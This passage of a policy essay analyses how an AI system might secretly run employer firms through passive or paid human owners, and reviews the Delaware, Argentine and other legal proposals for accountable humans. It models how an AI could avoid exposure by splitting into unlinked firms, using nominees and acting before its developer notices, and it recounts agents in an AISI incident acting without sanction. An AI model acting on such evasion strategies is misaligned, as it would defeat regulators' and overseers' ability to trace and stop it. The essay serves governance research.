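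The formula gives only the chance that the whole operation stays secret, and an AI system might accept losing one warehouse in a hundred. Whether that loss would matter depends on how easily an investigator could get from one firm to the next.

### What happens when the firms are linked

Firms directed by the same AI system would probably share an owner, a payment account, a supplier or something similar. Such links can arise without anyone planning them, as they did in AISI's incident. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

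The table below compares four ways of employing 1,000 workers, about the lower end of Cotra's guess. Each firm has its own 2% yearly risk of being exposed. In a linked group, exposing one firm exposes all of them at once.

| Arrangement | No exposure in one year | No exposure in three years | Average number of workers left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm of 1,000 | 98% | 94% | 941 |
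| 100 unlinked firms of ten | 13% | 0.2% | 941 |
| 100 firms in ten linked groups | 13% | 0.2% | 545 |
| 100 firms, all linked | 13% | 0.2% | 2 |

The first two rows have the same average because splitting up the workforce doesn't change each worker's chance of losing their job. With a single firm, the AI system would most likely keep all 1,000 workers, but it would have a 6% chance of losing everyone. With a hundred unlinked firms, it would almost certainly lose a few firms and keep the rest. Links between the firms remove that protection, and if all the firms were linked, the AI system would almost certainly lose the whole workforce.

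Links between the firms can also make the first exposure less likely. If one person owned all 100 firms and was the only one who could expose them, there would be one source of risk instead of 100. That person's name would then appear in 100 sets of tax and bank records, which should be conspicuous, but the IRS has been slow to notice such repetition before.

### Many small firms or one large one?

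On these assumptions, one large firm with a real owner is much easier to keep secret than a hundred small ones. It goes through company formation, the EIN application and the bank's identity check once, and does not have to repeat them to hire another 900 people. A hundred small firms would each have to go through all three. If each had a different owner, the AI system would also depend on a hundred people keeping quiet or staying uninterested.

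The weak point in this comparison is the assumption that a firm with 1,000 workers is no more likely to attract attention than a firm with ten. A large employer has bigger customers, lenders who want to meet the management, and probably human managers who talk to each other. But the large firm would still be the safer choice unless its chance of exposure reached 87% a year, which is the chance that at least one of the hundred small firms would give the operation away.

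Workers can also expose an employer, and there are 1,000 of them whether they work for one large firm or a hundred small ones. Suppose each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of finding out and telling someone. The chance that none of them does so in a year is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Combined with the 2% risk per firm, this leaves a 36% chance that the large firm gets through one year undiscovered, and about a 5% chance that all hundred small firms do. Independence is a poor assumption here as well, because one worker's suspicions would spread to colleagues.

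A single passive owner who changed their mind could also end all 1,000 jobs at a large firm by closing its bank account, but only ten at a small firm.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that exposure ends a firm, which may overstate the setback to the AI system. The authorities might have no obvious grounds to close a lawful business with a real owner.

### Barrier, delay or record

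The checks are probably a serious barrier to an AI system acting alone, at least for now. The evidence for this is the RepliBench failures and the human help behind every well-documented AI-run business so far. That evidence is getting old, however, and some in the industry doubt the controls. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

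With a willing owner, the checks add delay and cost. The paperwork might take a few weeks. The American helpers in the Wang case shared at most 14% of the scheme's revenue, and a fee of 14% on the ten-person warehouse's wages would come to about $58,000 a year, which is a significant but hardly prohibitive expense for a small business. A delay of weeks could matter to an AI system that had to act before its developer noticed something wrong. It would matter much less to one that could wait, especially if AI systems become harder to shut down within months, as METR expects. Finding a willing owner could take far longer than the paperwork, but there is no good evidence on how long.

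The remaining view is that the checks matter mainly because they leave records. In the model, good records hardly change the chance that somebody exposes the first firm, but they let an investigator with bank, tax and payroll files follow a shared name or account to the other firms. With a hundred firms, this tracing could reduce the number of workers an AI system keeps from 941 to two.

This seems the strongest case for the checks once a real person is willing to be named, and AISI's incident is a rough parallel. The agents' unsanctioned activity went on for up to three days before an alert about unusual network traffic. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour and used its records to work out what the agents had done. But AISI had full transcripts and control of the machines, while an investigator looking into a warehouse would have to request files from several banks and agencies.

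Records also have little effect on a single large firm with one truthful owner, since there are no other firms to find. Discovery then depends almost entirely on whether the owner, a manager or a worker tells somebody.

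## Should every company have an accountable human?

Some researchers want the law to require every company to have a person who can be compelled to answer questions about it. This makes sense if an AI-run employer is exposed only when somebody close to it talks. Delaware and Argentina are considering whether to allow companies that AI systems would run openly, and legal scholars disagree about whether that would make AI systems easier or harder to hold to account.

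### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

In June 2026, a Delaware committee proposed a new kind of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. The draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would have an AI agent manage the company without routine human supervision. Each AIC would have exactly one member, either an individual or a Delaware company, partnership or trust. The member would choose the AI agent, receive the profits and name a human representative. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes this as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, but the member could dissolve the company at any time.

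An AIC would be much easier to recognize than an ordinary LLC with a passive owner. Its name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for, and its public certificate of formation would name the member and state that an AI agent runs the business. Its registered agent would need a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 other clients that are not AICs. The registered agent would also keep the representative's contact details and follow state rules on verifying identities.

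Courts often need to decide what a defendant knew and intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft would presume that an AI agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. It would also require the agent to keep a signed record of every action.

The member would have to keep the company adequately funded. Suppose the state set the minimum capital at $50,000 and the ten-person warehouse owed $30,000. The warehouse would need more than $80,000 in total assets, including at least $50,000 in cash or similar holdings. If it fell short, the member would have to add money, and a creditor could enforce that duty. Workers with unpaid wages are creditors, so the duty would protect them better than an ordinary LLC does.

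In return, the member of an adequately funded AIC would get a stronger liability shield. The draft would stop creditors from holding the member liable under agency law, which can make people responsible for those who act on their behalf. The member would still be liable for using the company to commit fraud or willfully break the law, and for allowing business that they knew, or should have known, fell outside its stated purpose.

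Delaware would first test these companies in a supervised trial, and each test could last up to 24 months. A committee that includes the state's Attorney General and Chief Justice would decide whom to admit, and applicants would have to swear that they could shut down the AI agent. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

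The trial might not suit an employer, because companies could test their ideas only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities, excluding individuals. Read literally, the draft might prevent an AIC from testing whether an AI agent can hire warehouse workers directly, although the AIC could probably pay an employer of record. The drafters may not have intended this restriction.

### Could a chain of companies leave out the human?

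Suppose software directs an LLC whose only member is another LLC, and the first LLC forms an AIC. The draft forbids one AIC from owning another, but ordinary LLCs can own them. It does not require anyone to trace the chain of owners to a person.

The AIC would still need a human representative who accepts the authority of Delaware's courts in cases about the company. That person would not have to own the company, understand it or make any of its decisions. A chain of entities could therefore leave no active human behind the member, and the representative could be a nominee.

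This would be harder during the trial. Only entities could apply, which makes such a chain possible, but the committee would see the names and any criminal records of the applicant's key personnel. It would also have to find that the applicant understood the test and could stop it. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, wants to make AICs a permanent part of state law if the trial goes well, according to Spotlight Delaware. A permanent version without the committee would rely much more on the representative. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring the representative to have the power to stop the AI agent.

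### Objections to the Delaware draft

The proposal is still a draft. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly, which is likely to consider it in 2027.

Supporters argue that the state should regulate what AI agents are already doing. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, says that these agents make transactions and that no one is clearly responsible for their mistakes. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) cite a 2023 essay, co-written by Nay, which argues that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year.

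On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The same article reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, found the liability shield too generous and poorly justified.

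Baker's criticism is strongest for accidents. A supplier can refuse to deal with an AIC or demand payment in advance, but a pedestrian hit by its delivery van has no such choice. If the injury cost $1 million and the company had $100,000 and no insurance, the shield could leave the pedestrian with most of the loss. How much victims could recover depends heavily on the minimum capital requirement, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State.

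Quinn also objects that the draft would exempt many records from Delaware's freedom of information law. Investigators would lose little, because the state could share the records with other agencies and give them to grand juries. But journalists and workers could not read a company's reports about what had gone wrong. The committee would have until six months after the last test to publish its findings, so people who wanted to object while the tests were running might not see them in time.

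### Argentina's automated companies

On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Under Article 14, such a company would have to declare in its charter that it is automated and include "Automatizada" in its name. It would also have to pay from its own assets for any harm its AI agents cause.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, supports the idea but criticizes the bill for including no registry of AI agents and no disclosure of beneficial owners. Without these, a victim may be unable to find out which company's agent caused the harm, and the rule on paying for damage would then be useless.

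President Javier Milei argued for "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June, according to Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?* The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. *A Company That Was Nobody* reports that Milei replied by quoting Harari's own book to argue that humans have always used fictions to organize collective work.

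Milei is right that companies are legal fictions, but this doesn't answer Harari's objection. Until now humans have made the decisions inside those fictions, and Harari worries about what happens when they no longer do. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have a better reply. They argue that AI agents will enter these systems anyway, so the choice is whether they do so anonymously or with names and assets that the law can reach.

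### Companies that humans own and AI systems run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) set out their own proposal in more detail in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. None of the AI systems accepts responsibility, and some no longer exist.

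They argue that the law has two problems to solve. The first, "thin identity", is linking an AI system's action to a human principal who can be sued or prosecuted. The second, "thick identity", is telling AI agents apart, so that a penalty affects the one that misbehaved.

One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. The government would record its beneficial owners and issue it a secure digital key. Only actions approved with the key would legally count as the company's own. The owners would give the key to an AI manager, which could then grant limited permissions to other AI agents.

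The key and the ownership record would provide thin identity. The argument for thick identity is more speculative:

1. An AI agent needs resources, especially computing power, to pursue almost any goal.
2. If the A-corp holds those resources, its AI manager has a reason to protect them.
3. The manager will therefore share its authority only with agents that have the same goals, since a careless or hostile one could waste the money or get the company fined.
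4. Companies that do this badly will run out of resources, and those that survive will behave like single agents that fines can deter.

Recording who owns the company and which company acted would help almost any investigation. The deterrence argument is weaker for an AI system with a short-term goal. A system that needed ten workers for only a year might not be deterred by a fine in the third year.

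A hidden employer could also easily avoid the proposal. Arbel and colleagues would require registration in high-stakes industries such as finance and healthcare. That might not cover a warehouse, so the AI system could keep using an ordinary LLC with a passive owner. Delaware's draft has the same weakness because it would not require an AI-run LLC to become an AIC.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, also sees legal personhood as a practical tool. Brensing argues that current law sometimes cannot satisfactorily attribute an AI system's actions to its developers, operators or users. Personhood would provide a defendant in such cases, but a defendant with no money would be of little use to the victim.

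### Machine corporations that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, want to prevent companies run by AI. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) describes their study of these "machine corporations", or M-corps. An M-corp could be an ordinary company run by software, so state bans on AI personhood would offer little protection.

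The first concern is deterrence. Suppose a company could save $100,000 by breaking a safety rule, with a 10% chance of a $500,000 fine. The expected fine is $50,000, so a company that cared only about money would break the rule. A human manager who faced a 10% chance of prison might obey it. If the company had only $80,000 to lose, its expected loss would fall to $8,000, and raising the fine would make no difference. A minimum capital requirement would give the company more to lose, but it would not replace the threat of prison.

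Hoel and Aguirre also describe thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or the EU. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. The group could therefore survive a penalty that destroyed any one of its companies.

This would take more paperwork than the scenario suggests. The Marshall Islands requires each DAO LLC to report its beneficial owners every year. One willing person might appear in many of those reports, but that would link the companies. Moving workers to a new company is also slower than moving money, because the workers would have to agree to change employers.

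Prosecutors would have trouble proving what an M-corp intended. The evidence might be spread across millions or billions of documents of AI reasoning, some in forms that humans can't easily read. Delaware's presumption of intent partly addresses this problem. Hoel and Aguirre would go further and ban AI reasoning that people cannot read. They also want a national registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, and suggest that new FATF standards could cut M-corps off from banks.

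Their main proposal is that every company should have at least one identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. This addresses the right question, but it would be hard to enforce because the records that show whether an owner still makes decisions are mostly inside the company, and a regulator would need a reason to ask for them.

#### Is the power to dissolve a company enough?

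In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) offer a reason to worry less about AI-run corporations, which is that a state can dissolve the companies it creates. They consider it a harder case if the law recognized an AI system as a natural person with a right to go on existing.

Corporate personhood would not give an AI system a right to survive, but dissolving a company doesn't switch off the software that ran it. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, the same software would already be running the next company. Dissolution would do more damage to an AI-run warehouse, which could lose its lease, bank account and staff. But the authorities would first have to find it and establish grounds to act. Delaware's draft would normally require a court to find cause, such as unlawful activity or too little capital.

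### California's rule against blaming the AI

California has adopted a narrower rule that does not require a new kind of company. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose the AI system at the warehouse schedules a forklift driver for far too many hours, and the exhausted driver injures a visitor. The company can't escape the visitor's lawsuit by saying that the software chose the schedule by itself. The company can still argue that the schedule didn't cause the accident or that someone else was at fault.

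In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special law when it rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own wrong advice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this as the current approach to AI responsibility, in which the law traces every action of an AI system to a legal person and ultimately to humans.

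AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI for the harm, but it does not make anyone liable who wasn't before. The LLC would normally still protect the warehouse's passive owner. If the warehouse were a Delaware AIC operating in California, it could not blame its AI agent, but under Delaware's draft, Delaware law would determine whether the member had to pay. AB 316 also does not help reveal an AI-run employer that has harmed nobody.

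### A human verified in person

Knobel proposes a simpler rule in ACAMS Today to prevent "humanless companies". At least one human would have to prove their identity in person when a company is formed, perhaps at a police station or bank. Countries would suspend remote company formation until they could reliably detect AI-generated video. They could also require that the human live in the country, or that a licensed professional, who would risk losing their license, confirm that the person exists.

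The check would be repeated at every change of ownership, because otherwise an AI system could buy a ready-made company whose founder had already passed. The rule would also prevent two companies from owning each other with no human involved. Knobel wants the verified person to be liable when no other human is, or when the only other human gave the AI system a distant and unrelated instruction.

In-person checks would be a strong barrier to invented people, since software cannot appear at a police station. They would take up some of honest founders' time, especially where people can now form a company online. But a founder who gradually lets an AI system run the warehouse never transfers any shares, so nothing would trigger a second check, and the founder would pass one anyway.

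The proposals ask for different things from the human, and none would reliably expose that founder:

| Proposal | Human required | What the human must do | Effect on the passive warehouse founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware draft | A representative; the member may be a company | Act for the member when needed | None if the warehouse stays an ordinary LLC |
| Argentina's bill | None to run the company | Nothing in management | None if the warehouse stays an ordinary company |
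| A-corp | Identifiable owners | Answer for harm they could reasonably have prevented | Probably none outside high-stakes industries |
| Hoel and Aguirre | At least one identifiable person | Have real control and take responsibility | Complies if the power to stop the AI system counts as control |
| Knobel | At least one person verified in person | Be liable when no other human is | Complies, since the founder is real |

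### People paid to be accountable

Hoel and Aguirre concede that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Knobel's rule has the same gap, since he accepts that an AI agent could hire a nominee to appear in person.

Making the person liable would raise the fee they would want for taking the role. A 2% chance each year of having to pay $100,000 is an expected loss of $2,000 a year, so an annual fee of $5,000 might still tempt them. A person with no savings might accept less, because they could never pay the $100,000. Prison is harder to offset with a fee, but prosecutors would usually need to show that the person had committed a crime. Punishing people for crimes they knew nothing about would deter honest directors and be unfair to anyone the AI system had deceived.

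Licensing could help, because a professional with many clients would risk losing more than one fee. Limiting how many companies one person can answer for would make it harder to find enough people for a large group of companies. A regulator could also ask the accountable human to explain the business and show that they could stop the AI system, which would catch some nominees who had only lent their names. But an AI system could coach a willing nominee, and a passive owner who still had the bank password would probably pass without help.
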